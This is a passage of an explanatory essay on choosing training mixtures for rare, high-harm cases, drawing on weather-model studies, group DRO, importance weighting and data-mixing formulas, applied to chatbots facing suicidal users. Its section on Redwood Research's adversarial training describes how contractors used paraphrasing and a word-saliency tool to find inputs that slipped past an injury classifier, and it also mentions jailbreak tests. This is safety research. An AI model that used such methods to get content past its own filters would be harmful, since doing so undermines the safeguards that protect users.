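Weather forecasting allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can delete one kind of event from the historical record, retrain the model and see what it can no longer do. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A *gray swan* is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and forecasts further by taking each prediction as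 its next input. They trained it on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2015.

Sun and colleagues judged a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm intensifies. They prepared five training sets:

- all the data
- the data without any snapshot in which pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 hurricane, which removed a quarter of the snapshots
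- a set of the same size that kept all the strong storms and lost random other snapshots instead
- the data without strong storms in the Western Pacific
- the data without strong storms in the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each set and tested all 25 on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest category.

One test storm was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on strong storms reached Category 5 pressure. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 hectopascals. The other storms showed the same pattern. When Sun and colleagues started this second group of networks from a storm that was already very strong, the networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range in their training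 data. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no sign that anything was wrong.

The networks trained without strong storms failed only at predicting the strength of Category 5 storms. They predicted the paths of those storms about as well as the other networks did, and they were about as accurate on global weather and weaker cyclones, so the usual measures of accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

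Strong storms elsewhere made up for part of the loss. Networks trained without strong storms from the Western Pacific still predicted that storms there would intensify, and for three of the 13 storms they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs implicitly reveal location, and a network could have learned that strong storms happen only in certain places. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics remained in every training set but did not help. They form by a different process, and their winds and pressures are related differently.

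This is strong evidence that a model needs examples of severe events, or of events that work the same way. It is weaker evidence for oversampling, because the main comparison is between some strong storms and none. The set with random removals comes closer to testing oversampling. It lost only snapshots without strong storms, which raised the share with them from a quarter to a third. Forecasts of Category 5 storms stayed about the same, but a quarter may already have been enough. The case for oversampling is stronger when the natural sample contains only a few examples.

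### Later evidence from weather models

In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours. The most rain in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. This looks like the extrapolation that FourCastNet could not do.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found instead that GraphCast had relied on heavier storms in other places, as FourCastNet had with cyclones in other oceans. They trained GraphCast further on data altered so that storms like Dubai's in 2024 never produced more than 30 millimetres in 12 hours outside the Dubai area, but left Dubai's own record unchanged. The forecast for the 2024 storm fell to just over 30 millimetres, while accuracy on global weather hardly changed.

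The Dubai study also found that having severe events in the training data is not always enough. For five storms that each brought at least 90 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data included similar storms with up to 126. Some of this error comes from smoothing. A model that predicts intense rain in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the rain fell and once where it didn't, so it learns to spread the rain out. Training on extra copies of the heaviest storms might not prevent this smoothing.

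Newer models have a similar weakness. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The best, Google DeepMind's FGN, located storms more accurately than a leading physics-based system in about 90% of the 41 cases from 2025 that could be scored, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Chalumeau and colleagues removed no storms from the training data, so their results don't test whether FGN could predict a storm stronger than any in that data.

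*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, another DeepMind system, which was trained on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and a 10-megabyte database of nearly 5,000 cyclones. The training loss gave a weight of 10 to a cyclone's existence, top wind speed and central pressure, and 1 or less to ordinary weather variables. Five days ahead, the model's average error in a storm's position was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based global system. It also beat a specialised hurricane model on wind speed, and the global system on 99.2% of the comparisons for ordinary weather.

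So extra attention to a rare event need not make a model worse at everything else. It is unclear how much the weighting contributed, because the cyclone database also corrected a fault in the data. The global weather data is too coarse to record a cyclone's true peak winds, so a model trained on it alone would have learned the wrong peak winds however many cyclones it saw. Alet and colleagues also caution that the weights are hard to compare, since the cyclone data is sparse and enters only late in training. A chatbot developer with a few hundred answers from clinicians has a similar problem, because adding them usually improves the quality of the training answers and increases their number at the same time.

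### Low stakes and high stakes

A developer can wait for rare cases to turn up in real traffic if the model's mistakes in the meantime do little harm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of the model's decisions matters much. The developer then cares only about the model's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If users start asking for something new, the model does badly until the developer trains it on the new requests, but little harm is done.

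Christiano expresses this as a limit on total losses. Let d be the most harm that one bad decision can do, k the number of decisions before the model can learn from any one of them, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to do almost as well as a model that behaves as intended throughout, with a total shortfall of no more than a constant times

d · k · √T

The shortfall per decision then shrinks in proportion to d · k/√T, so it becomes negligible if the system runs for long enough. Mathematicians have proved such limits only for models simpler than neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks too.

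Cursor's autocomplete fits this description well. A bad suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, so d is tiny. Cursor updates Composer, its coding agent, about every five hours, which also keeps k small. But if one decision could kill thousands of people, d would be so large that the limit would be useless. Conversations with suicidal users are somewhere in between. One failure does not threaten the company or society, but it can lead to a death that retraining the model the next day cannot undo.

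For high-stakes settings, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues set the goal of avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment while keeping good average performance (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). Ordinary training can leave such failures in place because the inputs that cause them never appear in the training data. Such an input might be unlike anything in the data, or it might be of a familiar kind but too rare to have come up.

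### Training for the worst group

A developer who cares about the worst case can replace the average loss with a different target. In *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, the developer sorts the training examples into groups and looks for the model whose worst group does best:

minimise over models: the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L_m

Here L₁, …, Lₘ are the average losses on the m groups. Base rates don't appear in the formula. Model A from the earlier example, which failed every suicidal user, has a worst-group loss of 1. Model B, which failed one ordinary message in a thousand, has a worst-group loss of 0.001, so it does far better on this measure however rare suicidal users are.

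Group DRO also chooses a mixture. The largest group loss equals the highest average loss any mixture of the groups can produce, because the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group. The algorithm keeps raising the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss, so the mixture changes as the model improves. If the model cannot get a group right, for example because its labels are unreliable, the algorithm will keep raising that group's weight, leaving less weight for the other groups.

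In 2019 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO did little for large neural networks when they applied it in the obvious way. One task was to tell waterbirds from land birds in photographs. Most of the waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a network could classify most images correctly from the background alone. A large network can also memorise the 56 exceptions. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to correct, even though the network still fails on new pictures of waterbirds on land.

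Strong regularisation solved much of the problem. This means penalising large weights more than usual or stopping training early, which keeps the network from memorising the exceptions. Their loss then stays high enough for group DRO to act on. With this change, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

Two years later, Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues showed that much simpler methods did about as well. They balanced the groups by either discarding examples from the large ones or weighting the small ones more heavily, which made training faster and added no settings to tune. They also found that knowing which group each example belonged to mattered more for choosing between finished models than for training them. So a developer with a small set of labelled crisis conversations might get more from using them to test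 models than from adding them to the training data.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) also found problems with balancing in their later work on rarer events, *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*. They studied failures that were outnumbered more than 10,000 to one, and warn that discarding common examples throws away information and that repeating rare ones risks the overfitting described earlier. Their method first filters out obviously safe situations. It then trains a classifier with two branches, one on balanced data and one on a random sample, because rebalancing can damage what a network learns about the features of its inputs. Last, it refines the classifier using only sequences of events that ended in failure. In simulations of a lunar lander and a walking robot, it predicted failures more accurately than standard methods. These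 simulations are much simpler than a conversation, but the method keeps some of the benefits of natural frequencies while concentrating on the rare event.

### Training against an adversary

Ziegler and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested worst-case training on a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model added a sentence to short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. They counted any injury the classifier let through as a catastrophic failure.

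The researchers oversampled injuries from the start. In a test set drawn without favouring injuries, 2.4% of the passages contained one. For training, they chose story openings that were likely to lead to injury, which raised the share to 10%, and then repeated the passages with injuries up to five times. In an early trial the repetition seemed to help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

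The classifier then went through three rounds of *adversarial training*, in which people or programs look for inputs that a model gets wrong and the developer trains on them. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, then paraphrased those passages. In the third round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested substitutes. Ziegler and colleagues removed an equal number of the original examples each time to keep the comparison fair, so every classifier trained on 166,210 passages. By the end, adversarial examples made up about 11% of the mixture.

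| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in the ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages blocked in the ordinary test | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Replacing a ninth of the data made failures about twice as hard to find. It did not measurably change performance on ordinary stories, where the classifier was already missing only two injuries and so had little room to improve.

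Most of that reliability came from the threshold. The final classifier blocked any sentence that it gave more than about a 0.18% chance of being injurious, which included about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, because the story model could generate another sentence whenever one was blocked. Setting the threshold this way follows Elkan's advice on handling errors of unequal severity. It worked well on ordinary inputs, while the adversarial examples helped with unusual ones. A strict threshold may be harder to use elsewhere. For example, a chatbot can't replace a user's question with an easier one, although it can rewrite its own answer.

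Redwood Research had hoped to build a system that never, as far as anyone could tell, produced an injurious continuation, but it did not succeed. After adversarial training, the contractors could still find failures, although these tended to be milder. In one of the worst they found before the training, a character had lost his only hand, while in the worst of a sample from afterwards, the text only implied that someone's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, they got direct injuries past it. The classifier was small even for 2022, with 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues thought many of its mistakes came from not understanding the story. A larger model would probably make fewer of those mistakes, though they expected the basic problem to remain.

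### Extremes that nobody has listed

Critics of oversampling object that a developer can only oversample dangers that somebody has thought of. A random sample of real traffic can catch unforeseen dangers, but it catches the rarest ones only by luck. If a danger appears once in ten million messages, a random sample of a million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

One answer to the objection is to generate extremes instead of listing them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real hurricane and use a weather model to search for small changes in the initial conditions that would have made it far more dangerous. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but with slight changes the simulated storm turned west and hit the East Coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's.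 They found similar results for four other hurricanes and suggest training data as one use for such storms.

Neural networks can also generate extremes more severe than any in their training data. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had shown a generative model doing this realistically. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues came close in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026). They trained a model called StormGen on rainfall in southeast Texas after removing the 96 stretches of data with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave it the first hours of each missing storm and asked for an extreme one. For a typical missing storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its real peak intensity.

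This qualifies the cyclone result but doesn't overturn it. StormGen was instructed to produce something extreme, whereas FourCastNet had to predict, without such an instruction, that a storm was about to become extreme. Tsao and colleagues built StormGen for flood planning, not to supply training data. Still, a developer who needs severe examples could give StormGen the same instruction and add the resulting storms to a forecaster's training set, provided somebody checks that they are realistic.

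For language models, people or programs can act as adversaries and search for dangerous prompts. The developer doesn't need a complete list as long as the search keeps turning up new ones and training on those also protects against others. Ziegler and colleagues found some protection of this kind. Their final classifier resisted most of the attacks that contractors had designed for earlier versions. The attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that adversarial training left old weaknesses in place but created few new ones.

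The quality of the search still depends on the people doing it. The contractors drifted towards ambiguous passages, and the researchers found worse failures by searching in other ways. A developer also has to hope that undiscovered dangers resemble the known ones. Physics explains why cyclones in one ocean can stand in for those in another, and why deep lows outside the tropics can't. Chatbot developers have no comparable theory of which conversations are alike, so they have to find out by training on some and testing on others.

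## Calculating the share and correcting with weights

The training mixture determines both how many examples of each kind a model gets and the frequencies it learns. Matching and oversampling conflict only when the same proportions have to set both. Pollsters have long handled the two separately. To find out what a small minority thinks, they interview more of its members than its share of the population would justify, then give each of those interviews less weight in the national average. A developer could do the same with crisis conversations by calculating how many the model needs, including that many, and using importance weights to restore the real frequencies.

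### Sampling from the wrong distribution on purpose

Let f(x) be any quantity that depends on the request, such as the harm done by the model's answer. Its average in deployment is

E_p[f] = Σ p(x) · f(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing, so

E_p[f] = Σ q(x) · f(x) · p(x)/q(x) = E_q[f · p/q]

A developer can therefore draw requests from q, multiply each result by its weight p/q, and still estimate the deployment average. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. It gives the right answer on average for any q that can produce every request that contributes to the sum.

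The choice of q does affect how noisy the estimate is. The variance of a single weighted draw is

Σ p(x)² · f(x)² / q(x) − (E_p[f])²

The variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · |f(x)|. If f is never negative, the variance is then zero, because every weighted draw equals the average. Matching this exactly would require knowing the answer in advance, but a rough guess helps. In the earlier table of invented harms, everyday questions caused 12% of the expected harm, messages from suicidal users 29% and weapons requests 59%. To estimate total harm from a few thousand tests, a developer could start with roughly those proportions, even though weapons requests are one in a million.

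A bad choice of q can ruin an estimate even if the estimate is right on average. Suppose 1% of requests are in a language that the test writers don't speak, only 0.01% of the tests are in that language, and the model fails all of them. Each such test has a weight of 100. About 90% of test sets with 1,000 items will contain no tests in that language, so the estimate will miss these failures. Most of the other sets will contain exactly one such test, which adds ten percentage points to the estimated failure rate when these failures should add only one.

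Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe two ways to reduce large weights. One raises p/q to a power λ between 0 and 1. The other replaces it with p/((1 − λ)q + λp), which cannot exceed 1/λ. With λ at 0.5 in the first formula or 0.1 in the second, a weight of 100 shrinks to about 10. This makes the estimate steadier, but on average it now counts only about a tenth of the failures that had a weight of 100.

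Large weights come from the kinds of messages the developer nearly left out to make room for crises, not from oversampling alone. In the earlier example, where suicidal messages made up 5% of the mixture, no weight exceeded about 1.05.

### The best share for each kind of case

To decide how many crisis messages to include, a developer needs a *learning curve*, which relates the number of training examples to the model's error. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derives the best share of training data for each group in a population, and the same algebra works for kinds of request.

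Suppose the error on group g is c_g · n_g^(−a). Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, c_g is its difficulty and a is how quickly more data helps. If a is 1/2, four times as many examples halve the error. With p_g for the group's frequency and h_g for the harm of a failure, the expected harm is

Σ p_g · h_g · c_g · n_g^(−a)

One more example from group g lowers this by about

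a · p_g · h_g · c_g · n_g^(−a−1)

At the best allocation, this gain is the same for every group. Otherwise the developer could do better by swapping an example from a group with a low gain for one from a group with a high gain. Setting the gains equal and solving for n_g gives

share of group g ∝ (p_g · h_g · c_g)^(1/(a+1))

Rolf and colleagues left out harm, which can be included by multiplying the frequency by it. The next table applies the formula to crisis messages at 0.05% of traffic, with a = 1/2 and equal difficulty. The last two columns compare the result with a matched mixture of the same size.

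| Harm of failing a crisis message | Best share of the mixture | Error on crisis messages | Error on ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary failure | 0.6% | 72% lower | 0.3% higher |
| 100 times greater | 12% | 94% lower | 7% higher |
| 1,000 times greater | 39% | 96% lower | 28% higher |

As the first row shows, even a developer who thinks a failed crisis message is no worse than a failed recipe should include crisis messages at about 12 times their base rate. Returns diminish as examples accumulate, and the model has seen so few crisis messages that each new one teaches it a lot, while another recipe teaches it almost nothing. Rolf and colleagues proved more generally that if there are ten equally difficult groups, any group that makes up a tenth of the population or less should get at least its population share of the training data. However, oversampling reduces the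 average error only slightly, by about 1% in this example.

When a failure is 1,000 times worse, the matched mixture causes about 11 times as much expected harm as the best one.

A crisis share of 39% also multiplies the odds of a crisis in the training data by about 1,260, so this position needs importance weights as well as the formula. The weights would be about 0.0013 for a crisis message and 1.6 for an ordinary one. The developer would then account for the harm of a missed crisis in the reward or the threshold for acting, as Elkan advised.

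### What the formula leaves out

The most important assumption is that each group's error depends only on its own examples, so conversations about grief or insomnia do not help the model respond to suicidal users. If they do help, the model needs fewer crisis examples than the formula gives. The formula also ignores the possibility that data from one group can make a model worse at another.

It also assumes that error falls at the same rate a in every group, and that each example is new. In a mixture of a million examples, 39% is about 387,000 conversations. A developer with 400 answers from clinicians would have to repeat each one nearly a thousand times, and the model would overfit long before that.

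Finally, the developer has to supply the frequency, harm and difficulty. Estimates of harm are as uncertain here as in the earlier table, and a tenfold error can make the difference between a share of 12% and one of 39%.

### Learning curves on real data

Rolf and colleagues tested their approach on five datasets, splitting each into two groups and varying the groups' shares while keeping the total size fixed. One task was to tell whether the subject of a photograph moved by air or by land, and the two groups were animals and vehicles. Animals made up 10% of the target population. The average error stayed fairly flat when animals made up between 10% and 80% of the training data, and rose sharply outside that range. In general, the errors on individual groups changed much more than the average did, so a developer may be able to help a rare group considerably before the average error rises.

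For the photographs, the fitted values of a were 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles, close to the 1/2 used in the table, and data from one group seemed to help little with the other. The remaining datasets fitted the theory less well. Their exponents ranged from 0.02 to 0.21, and in most of them the total amount of data mattered as well as the amount from the group. In census data on income, the exponent was 0.02 for women and 0.21 for men, so a formula with one exponent for both groups doesn't strictly apply.

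Rolf and colleagues also tried using a small pilot sample to plan a larger dataset. They fitted curves to 5,000 book reviews, half from history and half from fantasy, and calculated the shares that should minimise the error on whichever genre had the higher error. On average, these shares gave a lower error on that genre than either equal shares or natural proportions, without raising the overall error. But the calculation was very unstable. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

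Their skin-cancer dataset shows how badly the assumption of separate groups can fail. It combined images from several medical studies, and the largest, with 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, contained only benign growths. Removing that study from the training data raised the model's ranking score on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

### When a group's share matters

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) examines why some groups benefit from a larger share of the training data and others don't. The researchers fine-tuned models already trained on a task, using 11 datasets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The tasks included finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, classifying skin lesions and detecting toxic comments.

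The results varied widely. The X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any, but the skin-lesion model was almost ten percentage points less accurate on images from one source when it was trained without them. None of the usual explanations predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data. Some groups that were scarce in the original training data, or that had poor results at the start, gained nothing.

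Alloula and colleagues found a better predictor inside the model. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and makes its decision from that. If the representations of two groups overlap, examples from one group can teach the model about the other. The researchers measured the overlap with *total variation distance*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. They compared only examples with the same correct answer, and proved that if the distance is at most ε, then

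change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

for any two models that use the same representations and differ only in how they turn them into decisions. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the groups' shares can move a group's accuracy by at most four percentage points.

They illustrated this with coloured handwritten digits. Colour is irrelevant to sorting digits into odd and even, and a model trained for this task was equally accurate on red digits whether or not it had trained on them. The digits' shapes do matter, and accuracy on digits under 5 dropped sharply when the fine-tuning data contained few of them. Across the real datasets, greater separation correlated with greater sensitivity to a group's share. The correlation also held when the researchers retrained the whole network, though its strength ranged from 0.33 to 0.93.

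For a chatbot, this suggests checking how the model represents messages before commissioning thousands of new conversations. If it represents veiled suicidal messages much like explicit ones, adding explicit ones may be enough, but if it represents them like ordinary complaints about work, the developer probably needs veiled examples. This is an extrapolation, since Alloula and colleagues studied only yes-or-no classification and listed data mixtures for language models as future work. They also found, as Rolf and colleagues had, that power-law fits were unstable, and they warned that a precise recommendation such as 35% women and 65% men would probably be unreliable.

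### Calculated mixtures for language models

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, came closer to the problem of post-training. They dropped the assumption that groups don't teach one another. Their curve for the loss in domain i is

C · (N_i + k · N_other^α)^(−β) + E

where N_i is the amount of data from the domain, N_other is the amount from everywhere else, and E is the loss that no amount of data removes. The term with k converts data from other domains into an equivalent amount of the domain's own data. To fit the curve, they trained a model on a small balanced mixture, then retrained it with a third, half, twice and three times as much data from one domain at a time. From the fitted curves they calculated the best mixture for a much larger budget.

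The calculation worked well for instruction following, mathematics and code. Li, Liu and Xing tested it on four models with budgets of 5 million to 200 million tokens. The calculated mixture's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, was on average 0.66% higher than that of the best of 21 mixtures tried by brute force. The best shares changed with the budget, whereas the total amount of data cancels out in the simple formula.

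Li, Liu and Xing then recalculated the shares for Tülu 3, a public post-training collection with six domains, one of them safety. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the safety score rose from 47.4 with the original proportions to 52.7. This is encouraging, but the score averaged tests of toxic language and truthfulness, which are very different from a conversation with a suicidal user. Average perplexity over the six domains improved, as the method intended, but perplexity on held-out safety data got slightly worse even though the safety score rose. Accuracy on a test of following precise instructions fell from 65.3 to 51.2. They suspect overfitting, because they had to repeat the small set of precise-instruction examples many times.

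Their medical experiment shows how much data from one domain can help a model in another. For a model meant only to answer medical questions, the calculation gave a mixture of 68% general instructions and 32% medical data. The model trained on this mixture reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for one trained on the same amount of purely medical data. That difference is too small to prove the mixture better, but replacing two-thirds of the medical data with general data evidently did no harm.

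*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), by researchers at Apple and the Sorbonne, reports similar success in using models with under a billion parameters to choose the pretraining mixture for a model with 8 billion.

The exponent a is still a problem, because different kinds of training give very different values. Li, Liu and Xing's three domains had exponents of 0.04 to 0.05, so loss fell very slowly as data increased. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found much faster learning in *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag problems such as harmful requests. They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels. The simpler kind of probe had an exponent of about 0.6 on one family of models, and the other kind had exponents of 0.8 to 1. Here is how the best share of crisis messages changes with the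 exponent, under the same assumptions as before:

| Exponent a | Equal harm | 100 times the harm | 1,000 times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07% | 5.5% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 12% | 39% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 18% | 41% |

If failures are 1,000 times worse, the exponent hardly matters, and a developer should worry more about the estimate of harm. If the harms are equal and learning is slow, the best share is barely above the base rate, so average performance alone gives almost no reason to oversample.

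Wu and Wei also found that larger models need fewer examples. On a model with half a billion parameters, a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance. On a model with 72 billion, it needed about 240. A share calculated for a small model could therefore be far too high for a large one. Probes don't change the language model they read, so these numbers are only a loose guide to post-training.

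Two fine-tuning experiments show that more data about a danger does not always reduce errors on it. *GR-SAP* (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics with zero to 30% safety data mixed in, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. At 10%, the harmfulness score of one model, OLMo 2, fell from 2.94% to 1.67%. But as the share approached 30%, the score of another, Llama 3, rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. In *DataRx* (2026), a little data from one safety dataset greatly reduced the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that get a harmful response, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With a second dataset, safety got worse as the share increased.

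*GR-SAP* attributes the reversal to noise in the added data. *DataRx* attributes it to examples that cover too few kinds of danger, which makes the model overfit to the kinds they cover. In either case the formula would be wrong, because it treats the ten-thousandth example as equal in value to the first. Both experiments used fairly small models learning a narrow task, so 10% isn't a general optimum. But a developer who calculated a share of 39% should check that errors are still falling at that share.

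### Weights that wear off

The other half of the position, correcting with importance weights, works only if the weights restore the real frequencies. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) found that they often fail to do this in neural networks.

Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights had the expected effect. After many passes through the data, this effect disappeared, and the networks labelled about the same proportion of pictures as dogs whatever the weights. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of the test pictures on average, compared with 78% for networks with identical weights but different random starting points.

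Weights determine which training examples a simple model gets wrong, because it can't fit them all. A large network can classify every training example correctly, so this trade-off doesn't arise.

In one test, Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, and the networks began to favour the other class. Weighting the loss to cancel the imbalance did not fix this. If the same happened in a chatbot, a developer who raised crises to 39% of the mixture and weighted them back down to 0.05% could end up with a model that still identified crises too often.

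Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why the effect fades. An example's *margin* is the amount by which the score for the right answer exceeds the score for the wrong one. With the usual losses, an example with margin m and weight w contributes about

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

to the total once m is large. A weight of 100 is therefore equivalent to subtracting ln 100, or about 4.6, from the margin. When margins are around 1 or 2, that is a huge change. But once a network classifies everything correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making all its scores larger. If margins reach the hundreds, 4.6 makes little difference.

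Xu and colleagues proved that when a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, training approaches the same boundary whatever the weights. This boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. The weights affect only how fast training gets there, and progress is very slow. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. If the classes overlap and no boundary can separate them perfectly, the weights have a lasting effect.

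*L2 regularisation*, which penalises large network parameters, stops the scores from growing without limit and preserved some of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not preserve it. How strongly the weights act therefore depends on a regularisation setting that has nothing to do with base rates.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated several of these experiments on a small scale. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the weights had lost their effect after about 230 passes, and L2 regularisation again preserved some of it. With unequal numbers, the weights did not correct the imbalance, with or without L2 regularisation, though they did on a simple artificial dataset. Vo also tested a change in the mix of subtypes within each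 class, but every network scored about 50%, the same as guessing, so the result is not evidence for or against the weights.

This matters less for language models if training stops early. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to stabilise. Natural language is also ambiguous. If "I can't do this any more" appears in the data with both crisis replies and ordinary ones, a model can't fit every example perfectly, so the weights should keep affecting which reply it gives.

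But a large model can memorise a long conversation by its incidental details, even if the conversation's meaning is ambiguous. Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of their pictures, and the weights still had no lasting effect because the network memorised the wrong labels. The danger of memorisation is greatest when the developer repeats a small set of crisis conversations many times.

### Drawing an example more often or weighting it more heavily

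If weights are unreliable, a developer can change the sampling frequencies instead. The two methods have the same objective, but Li and colleagues found that weighting produces noisier gradients, and *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) gives a similar explanation for why oversampling is more stable. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show that this noise can push a model away from the best solution as well as slow training.

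In their example, the model has one adjustable number, θ. One group of data pulls it towards −1 and the other towards 1. The second group makes up 60% of the population, so 1 is the better answer, but it makes up only 10% of the data. Each of its examples therefore gets a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6.

Suppose θ is already close to 1. With weighting, about nine steps in ten draw an example from the first group, which leaves θ unchanged. The other steps draw from the second group, and the weight of 6 makes θ overshoot 1 and land twice as far away. At the learning rate An and colleagues used, the expected squared distance from 1 grows by 30% per step, and θ eventually moves to −1. With resampling, the developer draws from the second group 60% of the time at a normal weight. Each such draw halves the distance, so the expected squared distance shrinks by 45% per step.

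A smaller learning rate would also prevent the overshoot, though An and colleagues show that weighting can still favour the wrong answer at a small rate. Weights well above 1 cause the problem, so it would be severe for a developer who keeps crises at 0.05% of the data and multiplies their loss by 1,000. Drawing many crises and weighting them down would avoid it, but the correction would then depend on the small weights keeping their effect.

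Sampling can't provide both many crisis examples and their real frequency at the same time, but it can provide one after the other. Li and colleagues' translation schedule did this without weights by oversampling rare languages first and then returning to natural proportions. In translation, though, the target language is always specified, so we don't yet know whether a late period of matched data would also correct a chatbot's estimate of how common crises are.

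### What would test this in post-training

A direct test would vary the share of one rare and dangerous kind of conversation from its base rate up to about 40%, keeping the total number of examples fixed and using new conversations instead of repeats. The developer would fit learning curves on small runs, calculate the best share for a large run, then train the large model at that share and at several others. The calculation would be worth using if the calculated share led to less expected harm than an experienced team's guess. If errors on the rare cases began to rise again at a share well below the calculated one, as they did in *GR-SAP*, the formula would be unsuitable, at least for data of that quality.

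To test the weights, the developer could train two models on the same oversampled mixture, one with importance weights and one without, and a third on matched data. Ambiguous messages such as "I can't do this any more" would be the most informative. If the weights work, the weighted model should treat these messages as the matched model does, but respond better than the matched model when someone really is in crisis. Comparing the models after one, three and ten passes through the data would show whether the weights' effect fades before training would normally stop.

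Reinforcement learning would need its own version of the test, because filters like the Olmo 3 team's change the mixture as the model improves, so a share calculated at the start would soon be out of date.

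## The case for choosing data by how it generalises

People who hold the first three positions disagree about how many examples of each situation to include, but they all start from the situations the model will face. People who hold the fourth start from what a model learns from each example and how well that generalises to other situations. On this view, a model trained on thousands of well-reasoned conversations about other subjects might be safer for a suicidal user than one that has memorised a few hundred crisis replies, so the best training data might be neither typical of deployment nor extreme.

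### When a mismatched sample teaches more

Suppose a model has to learn the slope w of a straight line through the origin, y = wx plus noise, and that inputs in deployment fall evenly between −1 and 1. After n examples, the variance of the estimated slope is

(variance of the noise) / (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

In a sample that matches deployment, x² averages 1/3. If the developer instead takes every input from the two ends, −1 and 1, x² is always 1, and the developer needs only a third as many examples for the same accuracy. The predictions improve even in the middle of the range, where the developer never sampled. But this works only if the true relationship is a straight line, because a sample from the ends can't show whether it bends in between.

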